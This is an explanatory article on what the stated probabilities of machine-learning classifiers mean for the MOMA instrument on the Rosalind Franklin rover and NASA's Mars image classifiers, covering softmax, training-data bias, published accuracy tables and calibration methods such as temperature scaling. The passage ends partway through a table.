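# Reading the probabilities of machine-learning classifiers in space science missions

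## What a mission team receives when a classifier reports a percentage

A machine-learning classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to assign a new measurement to one of a fixed list of classes. Planetary scientists use classifiers to choose rocks for a rover to examine, to sort images and, more recently, to identify the chemicals in a sample. Along with its answer, a classifier usually outputs a stated probability for each class, a number between 0 and 1 that is often displayed as a percentage. This number may be unreliable, so a scientist who has to act on it needs to know what produced it.

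In 2020, Eric Lyness, then software lead in the Planetary Environments Lab at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, described what a classifier might return after processing a sample's data. His example was in a conference press release that Lab Manager published as *Computers to Decide What to Tell Us in Search for Life*. The classifier would report 91 percent confidence that the sample corresponds to a real-world sample and 87 percent confidence that it is phospholipids. It would also point to a similar sample that the laboratory tested on July 24, 2018, and include the data from that test. The example illustrated the developers' goal and was not based on a Martian sample. Lyness added that people would still have to interpret the findings.

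The 87 percent in this example could matter a great deal because it concerns phospholipids, the main building material of cell membranes. Goesmann, Brinckerhoff and colleagues (2017), in *The Mars Organic Molecule Analyzer (MOMA) Instrument*, count phospholipids among the molecules that could point to living or recently living cells on Mars.

### The instrument and its deadline

The Mars Organic Molecule Analyzer (MOMA) will travel on the Rosalind Franklin rover, a European Space Agency (ESA) mission for which NASA supplies part of the hardware. It will look for signs of past or present life in the organic (carbon-based) molecules of Martian rock. The rover can drill two metres down, where earlier rovers reached about seven centimetres. Radiation tends to destroy organic matter near the surface, but two metres of cover should shield most of it, according to a 2024 NASA article.

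MOMA's central instrument is a mass spectrometer, which sorts ions (atoms or molecules that carry an electric charge) by the ratio of their mass to their charge. It produces a mass spectrum, a plot of how much material it detected at each ratio. For an ion with a single charge, the position on the plot is its mass in atomic units. Goesmann and colleagues mixed coronene, a molecule of carbon rings with a mass of 300, into a clay mineral at one part in ten thousand and fired a laser at the powder. The spectrum had a dominant peak at 300, where the clay alone gave no significant signal. Many samples will give less clear spectra, because minerals produce charged fragments of their own.

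MOMA can extract molecules from crushed rock in two ways. A pulsed ultraviolet laser can knock ions off the surface of the sample, which suits large molecules and leaves nearly all of the powder intact. Alternatively, an oven can heat a portion of the powder, and a gas chromatograph (a long, thin tube that compounds pass through at different speeds) then separates the vapours before they reach the spectrometer. MOMA has 32 ovens, and each can be used for only one portion.

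The laser normally goes first. One run produces several hundred spectra, which the rover sends to Earth. The science team then has to recommend whether to study particular peaks more closely with the laser, use up an oven on the sample, or leave it and move on, options described by Goesmann and colleagues. In 2022, Da Poian, Lyness and colleagues wrote in *Science Autonomy and Space Science* that the team may have as little as 24 hours to decide. Lyness explained in 2020 that the rover will hold a sample for a few weeks at most before dumping it and driving to a new drilling site.

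Under those conditions, even an imperfect program that quickly matches a new spectrum to known samples is useful. It will run on Earth, and its developers present it as an aid to the scientists there.

All of this work is preparation for a rover that has not yet launched. Goesmann and colleagues expected a launch in July 2020, and Da Poian and colleagues expected a landing in 2023. NASA's *Rosalind Franklin Support and Augmentation (ROSA) Project* (2026) now lists a launch to Oxia Planum, a plain on Mars, on a SpaceX Falcon Heavy rocket no earlier than late 2028. According to ESA's *Mars reentry*, engineers are due to join the heat shields to the rest of the spacecraft in early 2027, and the descent is due in 2030, after a 20-month journey. A full-size twin of the rover has practised leaving its landing platform more than 20 times, according to ESA's *ExoMars rover twin rehearses first drive*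 (2026).

The mission's funding is less certain. Payload's *SpaceX Won A Mars Mission That Might Get Cancelled* notes that the White House suggested ending NASA's part in the mission, which includes the launch, in its budget request for fiscal year 2027. In *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, Smith (2026) reported in November that the House appropriations committee and a Senate subcommittee had both rejected the deep cuts to NASA as a whole, but that neither bill had become law.

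### How a spectrum becomes a number

Building a classifier starts with examples that have known labels, and each possible label is called a class. For MOMA, the examples are spectra from a working copy of the instrument at Goddard, each labelled with the sample under the laser. Da Poian and colleagues trained their program on both broad categories, such as "pure mineral", and specific samples, such as the iron oxide hematite.

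Developers split the labelled spectra into a training set and a test set. During training, the program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the training set's labels as closely as possible. The developers then run the finished program on the test set, which was not used in training, and count how often its answers are right.

The 2020 release reports up to 94 percent accuracy in assigning a category and 87 percent in matching a spectrum to a known sample. The second figure happens to equal the 87 percent for phospholipids in Lyness's illustration, and the two are easy to confuse. The accuracy comes from counting correct answers across a whole test set, while the classifier calculates the phospholipid figure for a single spectrum, without any such count.

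In a neural network, that arithmetic usually ends in a step called softmax. The network passes the peak heights through layers of weighted sums (training sets the weights) and arrives at one score for each class. A score can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, $p_i$ is its stated probability, $e$ is about 2.718, and the sum runs over every class on the list. Take an invented network with only three classes and a spectrum that produces these scores:

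| Class | Score $z$ | $e^z$ | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phospholipids | 4.0 | 54.6 | 54.6 / 62.8 = 0.87 |
| Fatty acids | 1.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 / 62.8 = 0.09 |
| Hematite | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 / 62.8 = 0.04 |

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores. If we subtract 8 from each score, giving −4.0, −6.3 and −7.0, phospholipids still get 0.87. If low scores for every class were a sign that the spectrum resembled nothing in the training set, the probabilities would not show it.

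A random forest calculates its probability differently, using a collection of decision trees. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the spectrum, such as whether it has a strong peak at 184, where a common phospholipid fragment falls, and ends in a class. The training program grows every tree from a different random draw of the training set and allows it only a random selection of peaks at each question, so the trees differ. If a new spectrum goes through 100 trees and 87 end at phospholipids, 9 at fatty acids and 4 at hematite, the stated probability of phospholipids is 0.87. Some software, including the scikit-learn library, doesn't count whole votes but averages the proportions of each class among the training spectra at the ends of the trees, which often gives nearly the same result. Da Poian and colleagues tried a random forest, among other methods, before they settled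 on neural networks.

A share of votes measures how much the trees agree, not how likely they are to be right. If 101 trees choose between two classes, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of voting correctly on any spectrum, the correct class's share will be around 0.60, but the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. Real trees are far from independent because they are all trained on the same spectra, so the share can also overstate the chance of being right. If a compound missing from the training set also has a strong peak at 184, nearly all the votes may go to the same wrong class.

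### Why 0.87 is not yet a chance of being right

Softmax and vote counting both divide a total of 1 among the listed classes, with no share reserved for "none of these". A spectrum of a substance that nobody at Goddard ever put under the laser therefore still gets a full set of percentages, and one of them may be high. The percentages also depend on which classes are listed. If phospholipids are removed from the list in the table and the other two scores stay the same, the stated probability of fatty acids rises from 0.09 to 0.67 for the same spectrum. (In practice the developers would retrain the network and the scores would change, but the total would still be 1.) Developers can add a class called "other", but they need examples to train it, and nobody has examples of unknown Martian chemistry. The 0.87 expresses how strongly the classifier favours phospholipids over the other listed classes,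 assuming that one of the listed classes is correct.

Softmax also assumes that only one class is correct. That suits a laboratory sample of pure hematite, but a powdered Martian rock will nearly always be a mixture, and Goesmann and colleagues expect the laser spectra to combine peaks from minerals and organic molecules. Suppose a hematite-rich powder contains phospholipids, and both classes score 4.0 while fatty acids stay at 1.7. Softmax gives phospholipids and hematite 0.48 each. A team that read 0.48 as the chance that phospholipids are present would conclude that they were about as likely to be absent as present, even though the network had scored them as high as before.

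The percentage also depends on the mix of spectra in the training set. Suppose a certain pattern of peaks appears in 40 of 100 phospholipid spectra in the training set, in 6 of 100 fatty acid spectra, and nowhere else. A classifier that had learned these frequencies perfectly would give phospholipids a probability of 40/46, or 0.87, for a new spectrum with that pattern. If the laboratory had run 1,000 fatty acid spectra instead of 100, with the pattern equally common among them, 60 would have the pattern, and the classifier would learn to give phospholipids 40/100, or 0.40, for the same new spectrum. Da Poian and colleagues met a crude form of this problem. Many of their spectra came from calibrations and mechanical checks, and they removed these because mixing them in would "strongly bias the results". Even a carefully balanced training set reflects what people chose to test, and it carries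 no information about the base rate on Mars, which is how common phospholipids are among the samples the rover will measure.

Even if the list is complete and the mix is right, the percentages can still be wrong, because a classifier's accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, not on the size of the lead. Doubling every score in the table would raise the probability for phospholipids from 0.87 to 0.99, and halving every score would lower it to 0.65. With either change, the network would still pick the same class for every spectrum in the test set, so its accuracy would stay the same.

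Training partly counteracts this. The usual penalty grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability, so confident mistakes increase it. But the penalty covers only the training spectra, and a large network can often label nearly all of those correctly. After that, moving the scores further apart keeps lowering the penalty, regardless of the effect on the percentages for new spectra. Statisticians call probabilities calibrated when they match how often the classifier is right, and checking for a match requires counting correct answers on labelled cases.

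Outputs that contain two percentages, as Lyness's did, can also be misread. Da Poian and colleagues show a screen from their software that labels a spectrum of baked hematite "Pure Mineral: 94.8%" for the category and "Hematite: 100%" for the sample. Hematite is a pure mineral, so a sample cannot be more likely to be hematite than to be a pure mineral, and the figures contradict each other if both are plain probabilities. They are consistent if the 100 percent is the probability of hematite assuming the category is right. The mismatch would also be unsurprising if separately trained networks produced the two figures, since nothing makes such networks agree.

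Lyness's figures are ambiguous in the same way. If the 87 percent assumes that the spectrum comes from a real-world sample (presumably as opposed to a calibration run or an engineering test), the probability that both predictions are correct is 0.91 × 0.87, or about 0.79. If the 87 percent already accounts for that uncertainty, it needs no adjustment. Lyness did not specify which he meant, and he did not need to for an illustration. But a team with a day to decide whether to use up an oven would want the developers to have documented the answer beforehand.

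## How the Mars Organic Molecule Analyzer classifier was built

The percentages that the MOMA classifier shows scientists depend on decisions that people at Goddard made while collecting, sorting and labelling the training spectra. Some were technical choices, others were matters of preference, and most affect what a figure such as 87 percent can mean.

### Choosing the spectra

The spectra came from the Engineering Test Unit, the working copy of MOMA at Goddard. Over several years, engineers and scientists ran more than 300 solid samples through it and collected more than 500,000 laser spectra, as Da Poian and colleagues reported in 2022. Many of these runs were calibrations or hardware tests, so the samples were chosen partly to meet the needs of instrument development. Da Poian and colleagues call the sample list relatively small and "not optimal" for machine learning, and they advise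 future missions to plan a balanced set of test samples from the start.

A database called XINA holds each spectrum with a record of the sample and the instrument settings. The team used these records to select the scientific runs and leave out the engineering ones. In *Science Autonomy using Machine Learning for Astrobiology*, Da Poian, Theiling and colleagues (2025) describe preparing data from two instruments on NASA's Curiosity rover and warn that mission archives often lack key details of this kind.

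Simple programs that the team nicknamed "Goldilocks" discarded spectra with too little or too much signal. The team then rounded the mass-to-charge ratio of every peak to a whole number and stored each spectrum as a row of intensities, one for each value from 1 to 2,000. About 40,000 spectra, or 8 percent, remained after this stage.

The signal limits affect the percentages the classifier later gives. If organic samples gave weak spectra more often than minerals did, a strict lower limit would leave fewer organic spectra in the training set, and the classifier would give organic classes lower probabilities. It would also not be trained on very weak spectra, which the instrument may well record on Mars.

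The team added some of the recorded settings to each row, so the classifier receives them along with the peaks. This could help, because the laser's energy changes the spectrum. But if operators always used one setting for a certain kind of sample, the classifier could learn to recognise the setting instead of the chemistry. Its high percentages in the laboratory would then be a poor guide to its performance on Mars, where operators may choose different settings. Da Poian and colleagues do not list the settings they included.

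### Removing the misleading spectra

The 40,000 spectra still included many from operating errors or unusual hardware configurations. To find them, the team used clustering, which sorts unlabelled data into groups of similar items. One method they tried, agglomerative clustering, starts with every spectrum in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until a chosen number remains. In an example with six groups, one contained calibration spectra, another contained very noisy spectra, and a third contained spectra from an experiment on selecting a range of masses.

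The groups depend on the method and its settings, so the team had to choose between many possible results. They calculated two standard scores, the Davies–Bouldin and Calinski–Harabasz indices, which measure how compact and far apart the groups are. Groups can score well on both and still be useless to a chemist, because neither index measures anything chemical. The team therefore held a series of workshops where MOMA's mass spectrometry specialists, working with the data scientists, compared the groups on screen and judged which method best separated the useful spectra from the rest. The data scientists adjusted the programs between workshops.

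This was probably safer than relying on the indices alone, but it also meant that the specialists' idea of a normal spectrum determined what the classifier learned from. If an unusual but genuine spectrum looked like an instrument fault, they could have removed it from the training set along with the real faults. The classifier would then have to assign any similar spectrum from Mars to one of the remaining classes.

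### Labels and networks

Each spectrum has two labels. The first, taken from the database, is the name of the sample under the laser. The second is a broader category chosen by the MOMA scientists, such as "pure mineral" or "pure organic standard". *Augmenting sparse spaceflight mass spectra datasets for machine learning applications* (Da Poian, Hörst and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, lists ten categories and 67 sample labels for about 30,000 spectra.

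Both labels describe the whole sample, but the laser hits only one small spot at a time. In a mixture of clay and an organic compound, some spots may contain almost no organic material. Spectra from those spots still carry the mixture's label, so the classifier trains on spectra that are essentially clay but have an organic label.

The categories also depend partly on expert judgment. Da Poian and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the subjectivity or bias of expert analysts adds uncertainty to the training, and they were looking into using more experts and standard criteria. If two experts would categorize the same sample differently, even a well-calibrated 95 percent is only the probability that the classifier's label matches the one the original expert would have chosen.

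With the labels in place, the team tried six standard methods and got the most accurate results from a simple neural network. They then built two networks of their own. The smaller is a convolutional network, which slides filters along the spectrum to detect local patterns of peaks, and the larger has more layers. The team based these choices on accuracy, which does not favour a network with believable percentages.

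### The "Customer Also Liked" screen

Scientists see the results in a program called "Customer Also Liked", named after the suggestions on shopping websites. The user selects a test from the database, a spectrum from that test and one of the two networks. The screen shows the spectrum, the predicted category and sample with a percentage for each, and the most similar spectrum already in the database. The user can then look up the notes and instrument settings of the earlier experiment, which may help in deciding what to do next with the new sample. The team was also training the software to recommend settings itself.

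The published demonstration uses the baked hematite test, for which the classifier gave 94.8 percent to "pure mineral" and 100 percent to "hematite". Both answers are correct, as the test's name, "8528-BakedHematite", shows. The 100 percent is unremarkable if these spectra were in the training set, and Da Poian and colleagues do not say whether they were.

The matching spectrum may be more useful to a scientist than either percentage, because a chemist can compare two sets of peaks by eye. A poor match is a reason to doubt even a prediction of 100 percent.

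### What the accuracy figures measure

On the test spectra, the smaller network chose the right category 91.1 percent of the time, and the larger one 94.9 percent. They chose the right specific sample 89.8 and 90.9 percent of the time, respectively.

The sample figures measure recognition of familiar material, because a network can only name a sample that was in its training set. The category figures could have come from samples left out of training, which would be a much harder test and closer to the situation on Mars, but Da Poian and colleagues do not describe how they set the test spectra aside. The 40,000 spectra came from about 300 samples, an average of roughly 130 each. If the team divided the spectra at random, the training set included other spectra from the same sample for nearly every test spectrum, and accuracy on a new rock would probably be lower.

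Da Poian and colleagues also report three other measures for each network: log loss, mean absolute error and average precision. Log loss is the interesting one here because it uses the stated probabilities themselves. It is the average penalty

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of test spectra and $p_i$ is the stated probability of the correct class for spectrum $i$. A network that gives the correct class 0.87 receives a penalty of 0.14 for that spectrum, and one that gives it 0.09 receives 2.41. Lower is better.

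The published values do not fit their names. The figures printed as log loss are 0.847 and 0.915 for categories and 0.867 and 0.876 for samples, so in both tasks the more accurate network has the worse loss. That can happen, but the other two rows are harder to explain:

| Network and task | Accuracy | 1 − accuracy | Printed as "average precision" | (1 − accuracy) × 34.54 | Printed as "mean absolute error" |
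|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, category | 0.9106 | 0.0894 | 0.0894 | 3.089 | 3.089 |
| Larger, category | 0.9495 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | 1.745 | 1.745 |
| Smaller, sample | 0.8980 | 0.1020 | 0.1020 | 3.524 | 3.524 |
| Larger, sample | 0.9093 | 0.0907 | 0.0907 | 3.133 | 3.133 |

The "average precision" is the share of wrong answers, and the "mean absolute error" is that share multiplied by 34.54. The factor of 34.54 probably comes from how software calculates log loss. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, the software commonly replaces a probability of 0 with a tiny number such as $10^{-15}$, and $-\ln(10^{-15})$ is 34.54. If the software receives only the network's final answers, with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other, each correct answer has a penalty of practically 0 and each wrong answer has a penalty of 34.54. The average penalty is then the error rate times 34.54.

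Most likely, the names of the last three rows are in the wrong order. The row labeled "mean absolute error" would be the log loss, and the row labeled "log loss" would be the average precision. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks true members of a class above the rest. A perfect score is 1, so values between 0.85 and 0.91 would make sense. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but a match in all four columns is unlikely to be a coincidence.

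The mix-up does not affect the accuracies, but it matters to anyone using the table to check whether the percentages are calibrated. If the inference is right, the log loss was calculated after the percentages had been replaced by ones and zeros, so a winning class at 51 percent counted the same as one at 99 percent. Average precision doesn't measure calibration either, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. A network that was right 95 percent of the time and always reported 100 percent could have produced the same error rate and log loss.

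### Making artificial spectra

More data would help with both training and testing, but good data are scarce. Garvin, Roussel and colleagues (2025), in *Application of a modified commercial laser mass spectrometer as a science analog*, explain that the mission restricts access to the Engineering Test Unit to keep it clean, preserve its working life and keep it useful as a reference for the flight instrument. The flight instrument cannot be used to practice on samples that contain organic material.

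One remedy is augmentation, which means making slightly altered copies of real spectra and adding them to the training set. In their 2025 study, Da Poian and colleagues used four alterations:

- moving every peak by the same small amount, for example up to 1.5 units of mass-to-charge ratio, as happens when the instrument's calibration drifts
- stretching the spectrum outwards from its tallest peak, because calibration errors can grow at higher masses
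- raising or lowering some of the peaks, for example changing 30 percent of them by up to 30 percent
- adding random noise

MOMA scientists inspected the results for implausible features. The team dropped a fifth alteration, which moved randomly chosen peaks independently, because calibration errors affect all the ions together.

The researchers then trained the category network with 90 combinations of settings. They mixed real and artificial spectra, varying the proportion of artificial ones from 0 to 90 percent, and included all, half or none of the spectra of cesium iodide, the salt that MOMA uses for calibration. They also varied the number of passes through the training set, using 5, 10, 50, 100 or 200. One of their main measures was macro recall, which is the share of each class's spectra that the network labels correctly, averaged so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

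Artificial spectra helped most when training was short. Proportions of 50 to 70 percent gave large improvements after 5 or 10 passes, while 10 percent made little difference. Going from 70 to 90 percent added little or lowered the scores. With high proportions and more than 50 passes, macro recall exceeded 0.95. The best compromises between performance and computing time mostly used 50 to 70 percent artificial spectra, 50 to 100 passes and at least half of the cesium iodide data. Without the cesium iodide data, though, 50 passes on real spectra alone came close to the best result.

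These results are encouraging, but Da Poian and colleagues do not describe the test set, so it is unclear how well the results would hold for new samples. If altered copies of the same spectrum ended up in both the training set and the test set, the scores would rise with the proportion of copies even if the network had learned nothing useful. The study also does not measure calibration. Recall and the other main scores depend only on the classifier's final answers, not its probabilities.

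Adding cesium iodide spectra to the training set generally raised the classifier's scores, which is a reason to include them. But it also made this calibration salt more common in the training set than it could ever be in Martian rock, and the classifier's percentages reflect that mix. Similarly, augmenting the data with a thousand altered copies of a hematite spectrum may prepare the network for instrument drift, but it adds no new minerals.

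### Borrowing data from other instruments

Commercial mass spectrometers can supply far more spectra than a flight-like instrument. In *Are you prepared to leave 99% of your data on another planet?*, Da Poian and Lyness (2023) outline a method called transfer learning, which trains a network on the large commercial dataset and then continues training it on the small flight-like one. The network should then need fewer flight-like examples because it has already learned the patterns the two datasets share.

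NASA tested the idea in public in 2022 with DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions. The data came from commercial instruments and a replica of Sample Analysis at Mars (SAM), the chemistry laboratory on the Curiosity rover. In the first of two challenges, the instruments heated each sample to around 1,000 °C and recorded the gases it gave off. Contestants had to predict which of ten families of rocks, minerals and salts were present.

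The challenge was deliberately difficult for anyone who relied on the commercial data. In *Mars Spectrometry*, Shah and Qi list 766 training samples, of which only 12 came from the SAM replica. None of the 293 samples used for the running leaderboard came from the replica, but 64 of the 511 in the final test did. Contestants therefore had almost no way to check their progress on the replica, the instrument that mattered most to NASA.

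Dmytro Poplavskiy, a software engineer from Brisbane, won with a collection of neural networks that treated each result as an image, with temperature on one axis and mass-to-charge ratio on the other. *Meet the winners of the Mars Spectrometry Challenge*, by Shah and Qi, reports that his log loss was 0.092, against 0.324 for a simple program the organisers provided for comparison. A program that gave the correct yes-or-no answer a probability of 0.91 every time would also score about 0.09, and one that gave it 0.72 would score about 0.33. The log loss was calculated from the contestants' stated probabilities, so overconfidence worsened their scores.

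The output also suited mixtures better than a softmax would have, because each family had its own probability between 0 and 1. For a sample containing iron oxide, chlorine salts and clay minerals, Poplavskiy's program gave those families probabilities of 0.94, 0.996 and 0.99, and gave every other family about 0.01 or less.

Results were much worse on the SAM replica's samples, where the best average precision was 0.519, compared with 0.948 on the whole test set. There were only 64 replica samples, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. David Lander, who finished second, found that a program could tell commercial data from SAM data with 100 percent accuracy, so the instrument affects the data in a recognisable way. Poplavskiy had tried to compensate by randomly varying the background signal and blending pairs of samples. With only 12 examples from the replica, he wrote, "I don't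 really expect the model to perform very well", and he recommended using any further examples to work out why the two kinds of data differ.

The second challenge used gas chromatography and nine families of compounds. According to DrivenData, the winner had a log loss of 0.1443 and an average precision of 0.81. The organisers' simpler program had a log loss of 0.22. Shah reports in *Meet the winners of the Mars Spectrometry 2* that a bonus prize went to Dean Ninalga, who suspected that some of the training labels were wrong and chose a training method that tolerates such errors.

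*Leveraging Open Science Machine Learning Challenges for Data Constrained Planetary Mission Instruments* (2024) reports more than 1,150 participants across both challenges and presents this participation as proof that several machine-learning methods suit both commercial and flight-like data. In their 2025 white paper, Da Poian and colleagues conclude that knowledge transfers between instruments. The SAM results support a weaker claim. Some knowledge transfers, but a classifier's score on commercial data poorly predicts its score on a flight-like instrument, and the probabilities it gives for that instrument's data need to be checked separately.

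Transfer would be easier if the flight and commercial instruments were more alike. Da Poian and Lyness, in *Machine learning and data science for the future of planetary science missions*, suggest designing flight instruments to resemble commercial ones as closely as possible. It is too late to do that with MOMA, so Garvin and colleagues modified a commercial spectrometer to resemble MOMA. They replaced its laser with one of MOMA's wavelength and made the laser spot on the sample about ten times larger in area. The modified instrument detected four organic compounds in powdered carbonate rock, at concentrations from 1 to 500 parts per million.

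The modified instrument still differs from MOMA. MOMA fires its laser in a thin carbon dioxide atmosphere, while the modified instrument uses nitrogen at a pressure at least 50 times lower, which may change how molecules break apart. Garvin and colleagues also compared soil from Chile's Atacama Desert with earlier measurements from a prototype that follows MOMA's design. Some prominent peaks seemed to correspond but were one unit apart, such as those at 112 and 113. The cause may be a drifting mass scale or an extra hydrogen atom. A chemist can consider both explanations, but the network receives 112 and 113 as separate inputs because the MOMA software rounds each peak to a whole number. Training on shifted copies should make the network less sensitive to such offsets, but may also make it miss real one-unit differences.

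Garvin and colleagues have published their raw spectra, but the Engineering Test Unit's spectra remain the property of the MOMA science team because the instrument has not launched. For now, outsiders have to ask the team for the data to check whether the classifier's percentages are calibrated.

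## Testing whether stated probabilities match the error rate

Checking whether a classifier's percentages are calibrated takes little more than counting, but it is hard to find enough labelled cases that resemble what the instrument will measure.

### Sorting and counting

The tester first sets aside labelled cases that were not used in training, as when measuring accuracy. Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues (2021) report in *Mars Image Content Classification* that a network for labelling photographs from the Curiosity rover was right on 99.6 percent of its training images but only 74.5 percent of its test images.

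The classifier then labels the reserved cases. For each one, the tester notes the stated probability of the chosen class and whether the choice was correct, and sorts the cases into groups by stated probability. Suppose a laboratory does this with 100 spectra, each from a different sample:

| Stated probability | Cases | Average stated probability | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
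| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 0.96 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Below 0.7 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Here the first two points lie below it, so the classifier is overconfident in those ranges, and the third lies slightly above it.

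The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $M$ is the number of groups, $n_m$ is the number of cases in group $m$, $n$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the group's accuracy and average stated probability. In the example, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.08. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also describes the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group (0.10 here), for uses where unreliable probabilities in a single range could do serious harm.

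A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. In NASA's test set of images from Mars orbit, 81.1 percent belong to a catch-all class called "other". A program that ignored the image and answered "other, 0.811" every time would have a calibration error of zero. Testers need a second measure, such as log loss, that also depends on how well the classifier tells the classes apart. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) repeats its analysis with log loss and the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others).

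### What a hundred cases can show

In the top group of the example, the classifier made six errors, where a calibrated one would make two on average. A calibrated classifier would make six or more only about once in 70 such tests, so the overconfidence is probably real. The size of the overconfidence is much less certain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the group's true accuracy runs from 0.76 to 0.94.

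The other two groups show even less evidence of a mismatch. Their intervals run from 0.52 to 0.83 and from 0.39 to 0.78, and each includes its group's average stated probability. The middle group has the largest gap in the table, but with only 30 cases, that gap could easily be due to chance.

The calibration error also tends to be too high in a small test. Chance moves some groups above the diagonal and others below it, but the formula counts every gap as positive, so the gaps can't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the same three groups would average a calibration error of about 0.045 on 100 cases. Scores of 0.05 and 0.08 on such a test are therefore not a good reason to prefer the first classifier to the second.

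Measuring accuracy to within three percentage points in a group of predictions that are right about 90 percent of the time takes around 380 independent cases. MOMA's laboratory spectra aren't all independent, because many come from the same sample. If the network tends to get all the spectra from one sample right or all of them wrong, 1,300 spectra from ten samples provide little more information about accuracy than ten independent cases. The safest approach is to reserve whole samples for the test, use a few wide groups instead of many narrow ones, and report the uncertainty interval for each group's accuracy.

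NASA's image team had the same problem with photographs. *Improved Content-Based Image Classifiers for the PDS Image Atlas* (Lu, Wagstaff and colleagues) describes a 2019 version of the system that made many errors on drill holes. The team found that all 36 drill-hole images in the training set showed the same hole.

### Temperature scaling

Developers can often correct overconfident percentages without retraining the network. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax step:

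$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls temperature scaling arguably the most common calibration method, and notes that the best temperature is typically above 1 because deep networks tend to be overconfident.

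The developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a validation set, made up of labelled cases used in neither training nor the final test. For example, a two-class network might always give its choice a probability of 0.95 but be right only 85 percent of the time. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of 2.94 between the two scores. The log loss would be lowest if the network gave 0.85, which corresponds to a gap of 1.73. The best temperature is therefore 2.94/1.73, or 1.70, and it reduces the log loss from 0.49 to 0.42.

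Lu and colleagues found a temperature of 1.3125 for NASA's orbital images. If the same temperature suited the invented network that gave phospholipids a probability of 0.87, dividing by it would change the scores of 4.0, 1.7 and 1.0 to 3.05, 1.30 and 0.76. The stated probabilities would then be 0.78 for phospholipids, 0.14 for fatty acids and 0.08 for hematite.

Phospholipids still rank first, because dividing every score by the same positive number can't change the scores' order or the network's accuracy. The method lowers the stated probability of a wrong answer but doesn't correct the answer.

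Temperature scaling changes which answers pass a fixed threshold. With two classes and a temperature of 1.3125, an answer needs an original probability of about 0.947 to reach 0.9 after scaling. If a system displays only confident answers, much of the effect of temperature scaling is therefore the same as raising the threshold.

Temperature scaling can greatly improve calibration. In a test by Guo and colleagues, the method reduced the calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 percent on small photographs in 100 classes. As they trained the same type of network, its error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while its log loss got worse, so a network can become more accurate as its probabilities become less reliable.

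### Correcting individual classes

The same temperature $T$ applies to every class, so no choice of $T$ will correct a network that systematically gives fatty acids too little probability and hematite too much. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found errors of this kind in networks trained on ten classes of photographs. After temperature scaling, the average probability for each class still differed from the share of images that belonged to it.

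Their remedy, bias-corrected temperature scaling, adds a constant $b_i$ for each class, so the score $z_i$ becomes $z_i/T + b_i$. If the constant for fatty acids were 0.5 and the others were zero, the three probabilities above would become 0.72, 0.21 and 0.07. The constants can change which class has the highest probability, so accuracy can go up or down.

Vector scaling, which Guo and colleagues tested, also gives each class its own multiplier, so the score becomes $w_i z_i + b_i$. Matrix scaling makes each new score a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus a constant. For example, if a high score for one mineral tends to come with an inflated score for a certain organic compound, matrix scaling could learn to subtract a fraction of the mineral's score from the compound's.

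The more flexible methods need more data. With 8 classes, the four methods have 1, 9, 16 and 72 adjustable numbers, respectively, and with 200 classes, matrix scaling has 40,200. Guo and colleagues had 2,897 validation images for a network that identifies 200 species of birds. Matrix scaling raised the network's calibration error from 9.2 to 21.1 percent, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.9 percent. For a MOMA network with 67 sample labels, matrix scaling would have 4,556 adjustable numbers, far too many to fit with the laboratory's 300 or so samples.

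### NASA's Mars image classifiers

The Planetary Data System, NASA's archive of mission data, has a search site called the Image Atlas, where users can look for pictures of things such as craters or wheel tracks. In the version Wagstaff and colleagues described in 2021, two networks supplied the labels. HiRISENet sorted features cropped from orbital images into eight classes, and MSLNet sorted Curiosity's photographs, with 19 classes in its main part. The Atlas showed a label only if its stated probability was at least 0.9. Withholding a label below this threshold is called an abstention.

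The team tried all four scaling methods on the orbital images but only temperature scaling on the rover images:

| Images and method | Calibration error | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy at 0.9 or above | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital, validation: none | 0.073 | 88.6% | 94.2% | 13% |
| Orbital, validation: temperature | 0.013 | 88.6% | 97.3% | 31% |
| Orbital, validation: bias-corrected | 0.014 | 89.2% | 97.3% | 29% |
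| Orbital, validation: vector | 0.010 | 89.3% | 97.2% | 27% |
| Orbital, validation: matrix | 0.013 | 90.3% | 97.7% | 24% |
| Rover, test: none | 0.142 | 74.5% | 87.2% | 36% |
| Rover, test: temperature | 0.08 | 74.5% | 90.3% | 52% |

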